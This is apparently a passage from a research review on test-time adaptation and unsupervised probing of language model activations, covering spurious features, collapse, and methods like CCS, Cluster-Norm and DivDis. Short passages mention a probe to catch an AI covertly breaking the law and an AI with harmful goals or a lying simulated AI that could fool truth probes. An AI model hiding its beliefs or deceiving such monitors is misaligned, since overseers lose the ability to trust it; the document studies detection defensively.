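Drift takes many steps, but a spurious feature can make entropy minimization go wrong from the start. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* gave conditions under which training removes a network's reliance on such a feature. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examines cases where training increases that reliance. One test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land bird and water bird photographs. The background usually matches the kind of bird in the training images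 but often doesn't in the test images. In the group of test images that the network classified worst, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of what influenced the predictions showed that confident correct answers depended mostly on the bird, while confident wrong ones depended more on the background.

The paper derives a condition for when adapting to a single image does harm. Suppose the classifier is linear, and each image x is described by a list of factors v(x), such as the shape of the object and the background. The weighted sum is θ·v(x), and the predicted class ŷ is 1 or −1 according to its sign. One step of entropy minimization on this image changes the weights by

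Δθ = C ŷ v(x)

where C is positive. The step therefore changes the weighted sum of any other image x′ by C ŷ v(x)·v(x′). Averaging this over the test images of each class shows how the step changes the gap between the two classes' mean sums:

change in gap = C ŷ v(x)·(m₊ − m₋)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average factors of the test images in each true class. The image is harmful if this change is negative, because the step then moves the classes closer together.

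For example, a classifier might score shape and background from −1 (typical of land birds) to 1 (typical of water birds) and give both a weight of 3. If water birds in the test data average 0.8 for shape but −0.4 for background, and land birds average −0.8 and 0.4, then m₊ − m₋ is (1.6, −0.8). An image with a shape score of 1 and a background score of 0.2 has a weighted sum of 3.6, as does an image with the two scores reversed. The classifier calls both of them water birds with a probability of 0.97, but the first changes the gap by 1.44C and the second by −0.48C. Because their entropy is identical, no entropy threshold can separate the helpful image from the harmful one.

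Entropy does affect the size of the step. C is largest when the predicted class has a probability of about 0.82, and about a fifth as large at 0.99. An extremely confident mistake therefore does less damage than a moderately confident one, but it still pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

Computing m₊ and m₋ requires test labels, so the paper's method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), replaces the condition with a test based on shape. It cuts each image into a grid of patches, usually 4 by 4, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability of "water bird" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the prediction hardly depended on the bird's shape, and DeYO skips the image. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.40, DeYO keeps the image, provided its entropy is also low. The method worked best when the minimum fall was set between 0.2 and 0.3.

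The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds and on colored digits, where color predicts the class in training but is misleading in the test.

| Images | No adaptation | Tent | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, all | 63.4% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| Colored digits, worst group | 20.1% | 9.8% | 67.4% |
| Waterbirds, all | 83.2% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 64.9% | 54.1% | 73.9% |

On Waterbirds, Tent hardly changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group by almost 11 points.

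DeYO relies on knowing that shape defines the classes and background doesn't. That is a reasonable assumption for birds and digits, and shape was also informative on ordinary corrupted photographs. Among ImageNet images with severe noise and low entropy, the network correctly classified 49% of those that passed the shape check and 34% of those that failed it. The check therefore supplies information that isn't in the entropy. To use the same idea on a language model's activations, a researcher would need a way to edit a text that removes the evidence for its truth and leaves everything else in place.

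### When the shift merges two classes

During entropy minimization, a network can come to give nearly every image the same answer. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace this to a bias that is present before adaptation starts. The table shows how often a network predicted one particular class before and after entropy minimization. The tissue slides come from breast cancer patients, and the network had trained on slides from another hospital.

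| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Fog presumably makes many photographs look a little like a geyser. In the slides, differences in staining and scanners moved more than half of hospital 5's tumor images into the region of normal tissue. Nielen and colleagues argue that entropy minimization then treats the mixed group of tumor and normal images as one cluster and tightens it. But a small bias does not always grow, and entropy minimization almost removed the one for hospital 4.

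A small calculation shows how a large bias reinforces itself. Suppose half the slides are normal and have a weighted sum of −2. Another 35% are tumor slides that have crossed the boundary to −0.5, and the last 15% are tumor slides still on the correct side, at 1. The classifier therefore labels 85% of the slides normal, as it did for hospital 5. For simplicity, suppose training only adds the same amount to every sum.

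Each slide pulls this common amount in whichever direction makes its prediction more confident, with a strength of |z|p(1 − p), where z is the slide's weighted sum and p is its probability. Weighted by the groups' shares, the pull toward "normal" is 0.146 and the pull toward "tumor" is 0.029, so all the sums move toward "normal", including those of the tumor slides that were still classified correctly. The pull from these tumor slides weakens as their sums approach the boundary and reverses once they cross it, so training ends with every slide classified as normal.

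Others had suggested that a few images with very large gradients cause the collapse. Nielen and colleagues tested this by ranking the images by initial gradient size and adapting the network separately to different parts of the ranking. The results were about the same for every part, whether or not the network collapsed. They conclude that large gradients appear because the network is already collapsing.

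Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the idea that the shift moves images toward other classes. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, they found that the embeddings of misclassified images lie far from the final layer's weights for the true class and closer to those for the wrong one. That is close to what misclassification means in such a network, but they also found that the difference grows as the corruption becomes more severe.

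### Giving each predicted class equal influence

Nielen and colleagues' method, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), is meant to counter the bias by dividing each image's entropy by K·P, where K is the number of classes and P estimates the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted class. With each batch, the new estimate is typically 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the share in the current batch.

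In the calculation above, slides called normal get a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and slides called tumors get 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. The pull toward "tumor" (0.098) is now stronger than the pull toward "normal" (0.086), so the first step goes in the right direction. Adding the same amount for every slide would bring the misplaced tumor slides back only to about the boundary. A real network has many scales and shifts to adjust, so it can also move the groups apart.

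Across all pairs of hospitals, average accuracy with a ResNet-50 network was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Tent's accuracy varied widely between pairs and collapsed to about 50% on a substantial fraction of them, while DSBR's never did. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the corresponding accuracies were 31.4%, 32.2% and 49.7%.

DSBR does less well when its estimate of P is poor. If images arrive sorted by class, most recent predictions should be of one class, but the method wrongly treats this as bias. In a test with sorted images, accuracy was 38.2% with the usual running estimate and 46.8% with a slower one. On a small set of brain scans, where the original networks were weak, DSBR made one type of network slightly better and another slightly worse.

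Nielen and colleagues also tested DeYO on tissue slides. It raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 87.4% to 92.7% across the hospitals, but lowered accuracy on tumors from different organs from 86.6% to 76.1%. One possible reason is that shuffling patches is a less suitable test for tissue, where texture may matter as much as an object's outline.

The results are strong evidence that correcting the imbalance in predictions prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that merged clusters are the root cause, because the reweighting would oppose a dominant class whatever made it dominant. The unadapted ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.97 across the hospitals, so it usually gave tumor slides higher scores than normal ones, even where it misclassified many of them. This suggests that for many pairs of hospitals, the shift mainly moved the slides relative to the decision boundary and did much less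 to mix the two classes. Tent lowered the AUROC to 0.94, so it also made the ranking worse.

### Why some failures end in a wrong split and others in collapse

Both outcomes happen because the cluster assumption fails. When a network groups birds by background or places tumor slides among normal ones, images in the same dense group no longer all share a class. Training the network to be more confident about the whole group then also makes it more confident in some of its errors.

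The outcome depends on whether there is still a gap near the boundary. In Waterbirds, land and water backgrounds form two groups, so the network can become confident by separating them. Tent moved the network toward this real but wrong split without causing collapse. A collapsed network would get every image of one kind of bird wrong, but accuracy on the worst group stayed at 54%. In hospital 5's slides, most images lay on one side of the boundary, with no clear gap between the misplaced tumors and the normal tissue. The easiest way to lower the entropy was to collapse by moving the remaining images to that side.

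Drift can lead to either wrong class assignments or collapse. Press and colleagues found that the clusters stayed distinct while accuracy fell, so at that stage the network still divided the images into real groups but assigned many of them to the wrong classes. The 85% error rate after 50 rounds with unfamiliar images looks much more like collapse.

Only some of these failures can affect probes. Tent changes the activations and keeps the final boundary fixed, whereas training a probe changes only the boundary. Training a probe therefore can't make clusters drift or merge, though two classes may already overlap in the activations from new data. Probes are still fully vulnerable to spurious features, as the probes that separated "Banana" from "Shed" showed.

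### Two shortcuts to low entropy

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts by which a network can lower its entropy without classifying any better. It can enlarge all its logits, the class scores it converts into probabilities. Like enlarging a probe's weights, this changes no answers. It can also push the scores of every image toward the same class. In the paper's tests on snowy photographs, Tent did both. The logits grew rapidly, the scores of different images became more alike, and accuracy fell.

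*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists several later methods that skip images with high entropy. Nielen and colleagues think this helps because uncertain images lie near the decision boundary, so ignoring them opens a gap there. But Chen, Niu and colleagues point out that collapse would still minimize the entropy of the remaining images.

Their own method inserts a small linear layer before the final one and makes two predictions for each image, with and without the extra layer. Training lowers the entropy of the first prediction and penalizes any difference between the two, but the penalty can't change the second prediction directly. The extra layer can learn only simple patterns, so they expect it to learn the shortcuts first. The two predictions then differ, and the penalty discourages the network from learning those shortcuts.

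They say that this rules out collapse as a solution, but the loss still allows it, because the entropy and the penalty would both be zero if both predictions were the same confident answer for every image. The protection must therefore come from the path that training takes. ZeroSiam worked well in practice, raising the average accuracy of five networks on a mixture of all 15 corruptions from 29.9% without adaptation to 44.2%, while Tent lowered it to 14.3%.

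In another test, they adapted networks only to images that the networks had initially misclassified, as Press and colleagues had done, but used the most severe corruption and adapted to one image at a time. Tent lowered average accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%, while ZeroSiam raised it to 52.0%. Tent's effect varied greatly by type of corruption, even on a single network. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 28.4% to 42.9% on blurred images but lowered it from 8.1% to 0.2% on noisy ones, which is about chance for 1,000 classes. The blurred images probably still formed clusters near the right classes, so tightening those clusters helped even though every initial answer was wrong. Severe noise probably left too little of that structure.

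## How can a wrong split be detected and corrected?

A collapsed classifier is fairly easy to notice because it puts nearly all its inputs in one class. A probe that has found the wrong split is harder to detect because its answers are confident, consistent and evenly divided, as they would be if it had found the right one. Several checks can expose some of these failures with few or no labels for the target variable.

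### Planting an irrelevant feature

Researchers can use the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment to test any unsupervised probing method. They add one irrelevant word to a random half of the prompts and a different one to the rest, then train new probes on the resulting activations. They score each probe on how well its answers match the target variable and, separately, the added words. The second score needs no human judgment because the researchers assigned the words.

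A probe that ignores the words should match them about half the time. If the researcher uses 300 test questions and counts the better of the two ways to name the probe's groups, the average rises to about 52%. A score of 60% would be a warning that the probe may be following the words. The researcher should test many random starts, because Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could follow the words from one start and not from another.

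A low score on the planted feature doesn't show that the probe has found the target. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, used the language model Mistral-7B to repeat the test in which prompts include Alice's verdict on a movie review. Only a few CCS probes followed her verdict, but the probes' average accuracy on the review's sentiment was just 56%, and most had missed both features.

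The result can also differ between models, so a researcher has to repeat the test for each new one. When Alice's dislike of companies was only implied, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla reproduced Alice's wrong answers, but none did on Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the implied opinion less clearly. The principal-component probe on Mistral was 100% accurate on questions about companies, even though the model's own accuracy on them fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt implied Alice's opinion. This is good evidence that a probe can recover correct answers when the model's output is wrong.

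The test covers only the features someone thinks to plant. It also evaluates a training method on altered data, not the probe the researcher intends to use. Running the finished probe on altered prompts would test that probe directly, but it would still miss any feature nobody thought of.

### Comparing probes with one another

Probes with random weights provide a baseline. On some easy data sets they average 75% accuracy, so a trained probe that also scores 75% has gained no accuracy from its training objective. This comparison requires labels for the target, but a researcher without labels can still check whether random probes mostly give the same answers as the trained one. If they do, the trained probe has found a feature that dominates the activations, which may or may not be the target.

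Comparing probes trained from different random starts is more informative. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes on each of nine data sets. The table shows how much accuracy varied on three of them. The task in SNLI and RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in COPA it is to identify likely causes and effects.

| Data set and token | Worst run | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
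| SNLI, answer word | 49% | 86% | 90% |
| RTE, final period | 45% | 57% | 68% |
| COPA, final period | 47% | 47% | 52% |

A single probe trained on SNLI could have done no better than guessing. Without labels, a researcher can't measure a probe's accuracy but can measure how often two probes give the same answer. Probes that follow the same feature agree on nearly every question once the researcher matches their group names, while probes that follow independent, balanced features agree on about half. A mixture of high and low agreement among probes therefore suggests that the data contain several splits.

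High agreement between probes is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. On Chinchilla, nearly all CCS probes agreed with one another when the prompt included Alice's verdict, because they had all found the same wrong feature. The COPA runs at the final period also had nearly the same accuracy as one another, but that accuracy was close to chance.

### Reading the eigenvalues

Training many probes finds alternative splits only by luck. Schouten and Bloem developed a method that lists candidate directions in order, without random starts. For a direction of length 1, let s⁺ and s⁻ be the weighted sums for the two texts in a contrast pair, after normalization. If the direction is perfectly consistent, the two sums are opposite and cancel. The method therefore looks for directions along which s⁺ + s⁻ varies little compared with the sums themselves. One way to compare them is to subtract:

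Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² − Σ[(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] = 2 Σ s⁺s⁻

The more negative this total, the more strongly the two texts lie on opposite sides. Since each weighted sum is θ·x, the total can also be written as θᵀMθ, with

M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊

where X₊ and X₋ hold the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, one text per row. The best direction is an eigenvector of M, a direction that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Its eigenvalue equals the total above. The other eigenvectors lie at right angles to it and to one another, so together they form a ranked list of possible splits. Searching for directions along which the difference s⁺ − s⁻ varies most gives the same list, provided the researcher subtracts Σ[(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] there too. The principal-component probe leaves out that subtraction, so it can find other directions.

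Subtraction still favors features with a large scale. In the two-feature example with mirror-image pairs, the irrelevant feature has sums of 3 and −3, so each pair contributes −18 to the total, whereas the target contributes only −2. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing instead:

Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² / Σ[(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²]

This ratio is 0 when the sums are always opposite, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are always equal. It is 0 for both features in the example, so it no longer favors scale, but it doesn't distinguish between them either. When there are more dimensions than activations, many directions can have a ratio of 0, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit almost any labeling.

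The two versions had similar accuracy. They matched CCS on data sets where all its runs agreed, and usually fell between its worst and best runs on the others. The subtraction version was at least 93% accurate on the three data sets where the principal-component probe had failed at the final period.

The eigenvalues can give a researcher some warning, without labels, that CCS may be unreliable. Their signs are reversed here, so the most consistent direction has the largest eigenvalue. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, as one would expect if the two texts in each pair differ in only one prominent feature. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and on SNLI they declined gradually. The eigenvalues were closer in size on data sets where CCS was unreliable.

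On COPA, the top direction sorted the answers by sentiment, and the second gave the right answer 70% of the time. To find out what the top direction represented, Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme weighted sums. After a sentence about a host serving dinner, the option "His guests went hungry" had a sum of 3.2, and "His guests were gracious" had −2.3. Other examples also had unpleasant events at one end and pleasant ones at the other.

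The target may come second on RTE, as it does on COPA. On RTE, the direction along which the pair differences varied most was 49% accurate at the answer word, and the next was 68% accurate. In both data sets the useful direction was near the top of the list, but identifying it required labels.

More than one direction can also be relevant to truth. Schouten and Bloem applied a version of the method to statements about the locations of cities, with and without negation. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

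Reading extreme examples works well for a feature as recognizable as sentiment, but might fail for one that people have no name for. A single large eigenvalue can also occur with a wrong split, because if a character's opinion dominates the activations, it can produce the same pattern as truth does in the Amazon reviews.

### Failures without a warning

All the label-free measurements described so far can be the same for a right split and a wrong one. Loss, confidence, agreement between runs and eigenvalues depend only on the activations, and the four-cluster example showed that the same activations are compatible with several targets. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent. Their example is a probe meant to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody would have labels for the real cases, so nobody would know the probe was missing them until the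 consequences appeared.

Testing the method on a benchmark with known answers helps only if the benchmark has the same competing features as the real data. Researchers also use labels in ways that are easy to overlook. Canavan and colleagues, for example, took activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary mathematics problems, and used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". Both choices are reasonable in an experiment, but someone without labels would have to make them another way.

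A correction must therefore add an assumption or some outside information. The following methods are arranged roughly by how much they add.

### Letting many probes vote

If one probe has found the wrong feature, combining many different probes might help. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components of the pair differences. Each probe's two groups have no names, so probes that find the same split can give opposite answers. To keep these probes from canceling one another out, they added the probes one at a time. They gave a probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which reversed its answers. This method uses no labels.

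The vote reduces random errors, but it can't correct an error that most probes share, because it treats the feature they share as the target. In the two-feature example, four in five random probes sort the points by the irrelevant feature. Matching up the probes' answers and adding their scores therefore reinforces that feature, while the smaller contributions from the target partly cancel.

Ensembles of principal components did better on political statements than this argument might lead us to expect, but not on news comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried scaling each probe's scores to the same variance, so that probes along high-variance directions would not dominate. This made the results worse on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt.

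### Balancing the classes

A balance term adds an assumption about how common each class is. The usual version, Gomes and colleagues' regularized information maximization, prevents collapse by maximizing the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of individual predictions. This difference is the mutual information between the inputs and the predicted classes. *Turtle shell clustering* (2026) notes that the first term is largest when the classes are equally common. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM* (2023) mentions an alternative, allowing only solutions that agree with a few labels.

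Balance can't distinguish between two features that both divide the data in half. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* that any boundary with half the data on each side comes arbitrarily close to the maximum mutual information of 1 bit if it is sharp enough, even if it cuts through the middle of every cluster. Finding a gap between clusters therefore depends on the penalty on large weights or some other limit on sharpness.

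One proposal is to replace mutual information with a measure that takes distances between the inputs into account, such as the average distance needed to move the points of one group to turn it into the other. This favors groups that lie far apart. But in the two-feature example, the distance between the groups is 6 for the irrelevant feature and 2 for the target, so this measure favors the irrelevant feature, as a short probe trained on confidence does. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) points out that there is no agreed definition of a cluster, and that how good a clustering is depends partly on its use.

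When the true classes are unequal, a balance term can favor a wrong split over the right one. If 99 scripts in 100 are safe, the average prediction of a perfect classifier has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a classifier that divides the scripts in half by programming language. DSBR, which reweights images by how common their predicted class is, had a similar difficulty when images arrived sorted by class.

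If the researcher knows the true proportions, the objective can penalize departures from them. For data in which 20% of the answers are yes, one common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for the right split and 0.32 bits for any half-and-half split. Known proportions can therefore rule out some irrelevant features, but not one that happens to occur in 20% of the examples. The proportions are also often unknown in the applications for which researchers want unsupervised probes.

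### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues' Cluster-Norm method uses the structure of contrast pairs to remove some irrelevant features before training the probe. A word such as "Banana" that appears in both texts of a pair can mislead a probe only if the model also represents the combination of that word with the answer.

Suppose that, along some direction, this combination makes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations 3 for prompts with "Banana" and −3 for prompts with "Shed". Truth adds 1 if the answer is yes and subtracts 1 if it is no. The average difference over the whole data set is then 0, so ordinary normalization changes nothing. The average for each word is 3 or −3, and subtracting these separately leaves only truth:

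| Added word | Correct answer | Difference after ordinary normalization | Difference after Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| "Banana" | No | 2 | −1 |
| "Shed" | Yes | −2 | 1 |
| "Shed" | No | −4 | −1 |

Cluster-Norm doesn't require the researcher to know about the words in advance. It averages the two activations in each pair, which keeps whatever the texts have in common, and clusters the averages. Within each cluster, it then normalizes the "Yes" and "No" activations separately by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The researcher can then train CCS or any other unsupervised probe as usual.

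The table gives accuracy on the sentiment of movie reviews for Mistral-7B, with a misleading feature in the prompts.

| Probe | Random words, ordinary | Random words, Cluster-Norm | Alice's verdict, ordinary | Alice's verdict, Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

These are large improvements for a method without labels, though it is still less accurate than the labeled probe. The researchers applied Cluster-Norm only to the training data and used ordinary normalization for the test data, so the gains came from finding a better direction. Across six models, Cluster-Norm usually helped, but on Phi-2 it made probes less accurate when the prompt included Alice's verdict. It also didn't change how much accuracy depended on the wording of the instructions, because that test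 had no competing feature to remove.

The method assumes that a pair's average activation contains no information about which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption could easily fail, because a model might compute the answer while processing the question, before the final word, and represent "the answer is yes" in both texts. If the clustering algorithm then grouped together questions with the same answer, subtracting each cluster's mean would remove the target completely.

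A milder problem occurs when the answer is correlated with another feature that forms clusters. If 90% of the questions on one topic have the answer yes, then after that topic is normalized separately, truth contributes only 36% as much variance as it would if the answers were evenly split. Small clusters can be unbalanced by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs, and if both answers are equally likely, all five pairs have the same answer about 6% of the time.

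When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on math problems that included a professor's opinion, it did not noticeably improve either CCS or the principal-component probe. This may be because the pairs clustered by something like problem type rather than by which solution the professor favored. The opinion's effect would then have varied within each cluster, so subtracting the cluster's mean would not have removed it.

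### Asking for the same answer to a paraphrase

Rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so a probe for truth should give similar scores to paraphrases. The AI research group EleutherAI used this idea in VINC-S, a successor to CCS named for its four parts: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

VINC-S looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximizes

wᵀ[αA_conf + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup]w

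Here A_conf rewards directions along which statements vary widely, A_cons rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and A_inv penalizes differences between the scores of paraphrases. The optional term A_sup uses labels from data the researcher trusts to reward a large distance between the averages of true and false statements. The weights are α, β, γ and σ. The solution is again an eigenvector, so training needs no random starts.

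The EleutherAI team tested the method on 12 tasks with models that had learned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. The table shows AUROC averaged over all layers.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the averages for true and false statements | 0.63 |
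| Variance and negation consistency only | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency. Including negation consistency lowered the average across layers, while paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The team describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful, and the best settings' small advantage could partly come from picking them out of many. The test was also weaker because the probes used activations from a position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered.

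Paraphrases can exclude only features that change with the wording, such as a preference for certain words or extra punctuation. But rewording a political statement usually preserves its leaning, and rewording a movie review leaves Alice's verdict in the prompt. To exclude that verdict, the researcher would have to know already that it is irrelevant and write versions of the prompt with and without it.

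### Adding labels from an easier task

People who can't label the data they care about may still be able to label something simpler. Canavan and colleagues used labeled comparisons of two numbers in two ways. One was to weight each probe in an ensemble in proportion to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], with AUROC measured on the comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets about 55 times as much weight as one at chance, but if the other 127 probes in the ensemble are all at chance, it still has only 30% of the total weight.

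The other way was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the difficult data and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy task. CCS would find features that are prominent in the difficult data, and the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth.

The easy labels can exclude only features that vary in the easy data. A professor's opinion, for example, doesn't appear in a plain comparison of two numbers. In the two-feature example, the irrelevant coordinate would be 0 for every easy point, and the target coordinate would be 1 or −1. A probe with a weight of 10 on both coordinates gives the easy points sums of 10 and −10, so it fits their labels almost perfectly. On the difficult data, its sums are 40, 20, −20 and −40. It is consistent and extremely confident there too, so both parts of the loss are close to zero, even though it sorts every difficult point by the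 irrelevant feature.

Limiting the size of the weights helps, though less than labels from the difficult data would. When the weight vector has length 1, a probe on the irrelevant axis gives every easy example a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.31 on the target axis. If the confidence objective is entropy, the irrelevant axis has the lower total loss once λ, the coefficient on entropy, exceeds about 1. With labels from the difficult data, where the irrelevant feature gives wrong answers, λ had to exceed 3.2 for this to happen.

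Canavan and colleagues found that these methods sometimes did better than the others but solved none of their three problems reliably. The unsupervised part sometimes made results worse. When all or nearly all of the training scripts were safe, the probe trained only on number comparisons did better on the larger Llama model than the methods that combined those comparisons with the unlabeled scripts.

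### Learning several splits and labeling a few examples

The most direct correction is to find several splits and ask someone which one is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind, DivDis, for domain adaptation. DivDis starts from labeled source data in which two features may agree on every example, such as photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could use either the animal or the background, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which is intended.

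DivDis trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Each head must classify the source data correctly, but on unlabeled target data the heads' predictions should be statistically independent. The training loss adds three terms:

- the usual labeled loss for each head on the source data
- the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target data
- a penalty if a head's predicted class proportions differ from what the researcher expects, to prevent collapse

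Requiring the heads to disagree would not ensure that they use different features, because one head could use the same feature as the other and reverse its answers. On balanced data, two such heads have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as two identical heads, while two heads that follow independent features have 0 bits.

The source labels also exclude many meaningless splits. Suppose the only labeled reviews are positive ones with "Banana" and negative ones with "Shed". A split that groups positive "Banana" reviews with negative "Shed" reviews would give both the same label, so it doesn't fit the labels. Sentiment and the added word both fit, and the two heads can use the unlabeled data to learn one each.

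The researcher then labels the target examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. When two heads disagree on an example with two possible classes, exactly one is right, so every label helps the researcher choose between them. If the better head is right on 90% of these examples, a researcher who labels five will choose the wrong head less than 1% of the time.

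On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in the training images, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group with two heads and 16 labels. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8% when combined, and 36.0% when the researchers used labels to choose the better one. Choosing helped little, presumably because both networks had learned the background. In tests with completely correlated features, DivDis with four target labels beat two other methods that used 128. It did less well on photographs of faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method whose settings had been tuned with labels for each group.

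Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that the approach depends heavily on how often the spurious feature matches the correct class in the unlabeled data. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a related method that rewards heads for giving opposite answers. In a two-dimensional example, a version of DivDis that trains its heads in turn finds the target if the feature matches the correct class for exactly half of the unlabeled points, while D-BAT finds it if the feature always indicates the wrong class. On images, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points as the data moved away from each method's ideal mix. A researcher without labels can't measure the mix in their own data.

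Performance also depends on the network. Switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered it by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabeled data so that one architecture found the target while another did no better than chance, and could reverse the result with different data. Learning more than two splits brought no meaningful improvement, although a longer list should be more likely to include the target. If no head has learned the target, using labels to choose among the heads will still give a wrong split.

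The same two steps could work for unsupervised probes. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvectors provide a list of different directions, and on COPA the right one was second. Suppose the two groups are already named, and two directions make independent errors, one being right on 70% of questions and the other on 50%. On questions where they disagree, the first is right 70% of the time, so the majority of 25 labels would choose the wrong direction in about 2% of cases. The labels must be for questions that people can answer and on which the directions disagree. If two directions give the same answers to every question that people can answer, more labels won't help choose between them.

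## Can truth be singled out without any labels?

The most reliable way to choose between two balanced splits is to label a few examples, but nobody can label questions whose answers are unknown. A future model might know some of those answers. Collin Burns, one of the developers of CCS, argued in 2022 that consistency and a few other checks could identify such a model's beliefs without labels. Others replied that too many features would pass these checks.

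### A short list of candidates

Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, because few would often help it predict text. Knowing whether a statement is true, or whether people think it is, would help with many documents, but knowing whether Bill Gates thinks it is true would seldom help unless the prompt mentioned him. A researcher could find one such feature with a method like CCS, then keep searching for others that are consistent but uncorrelated with those already found. Burns guessed that picking out truth from the resulting list would take one to three bits of information, enough to distinguish two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) might be manageable.

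Truth can be singled out without labels only if the model's activations represent what the model itself believes. Burns argues that a good enough text predictor would benefit from representing what is true. If a prompt contained correct answers to several questions that no person could answer, he reasons, the model would continue with more correct answers if it knew them. He later estimated a chance of about 75–80% that future models would represent truth in a usable way, allowing for changes to their prompts or training.

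Suppose the two remaining candidates are features for the model's belief and for what a person would say. On questions too hard for people, Burns expected the human-opinion feature to be near 50/50 and the belief feature to be confident. A researcher could then tell them apart without knowing the answers.

This check relies on confidence again, and people are often confident about things they don't know. CCS is also a poor tool for it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the confidence loss rewards a probe for moving its outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, whatever the model's own degree of belief. The unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were often about as confident on political value judgments as on mathematics.

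Burns did not claim that CCS had already separated a model's beliefs from human opinion. He suspected that the models of the time represented only something like what a person would say is true. If so, experiments on them could not test the most important part of his argument.

### Beliefs of simulated people

Farquhar and colleagues expect any method that searches for the properties of knowledge to also find simulations of other agents' knowledge. A model trained on human text has to predict what writers who disagree will say, and it can do this better by representing what each person or group believes. Each set of beliefs can be logically consistent. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly, so its size may not limit it to a few sets of beliefs.

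The simulated agents can be non-human and can know at least as much as the model. An AI system with harmful goals might represent in detail what a well-behaved system would believe. A system evaluating whether it is wrong about a claim might represent an agent just like itself that disagrees about it. Both simulated agents would be confident on questions too hard for people, so they would pass Burns's check.

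Burns had considered one such case, a simulated AI system that lies. He suggested that a liar must keep track of when it is lying, which should leave detectable traces in its representations. This argument doesn't apply to a simulated agent that is sincerely mistaken, because it isn't lying.

Neither side has direct evidence about how many such features a model represents. The "Alice" experiments show that a probe can follow an opinion stated in the prompt, but Burns had already excluded people mentioned in the prompt from his claim. His critics acknowledge that they lack solid evidence for many such features, and they consider it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from other agents' knowledge.

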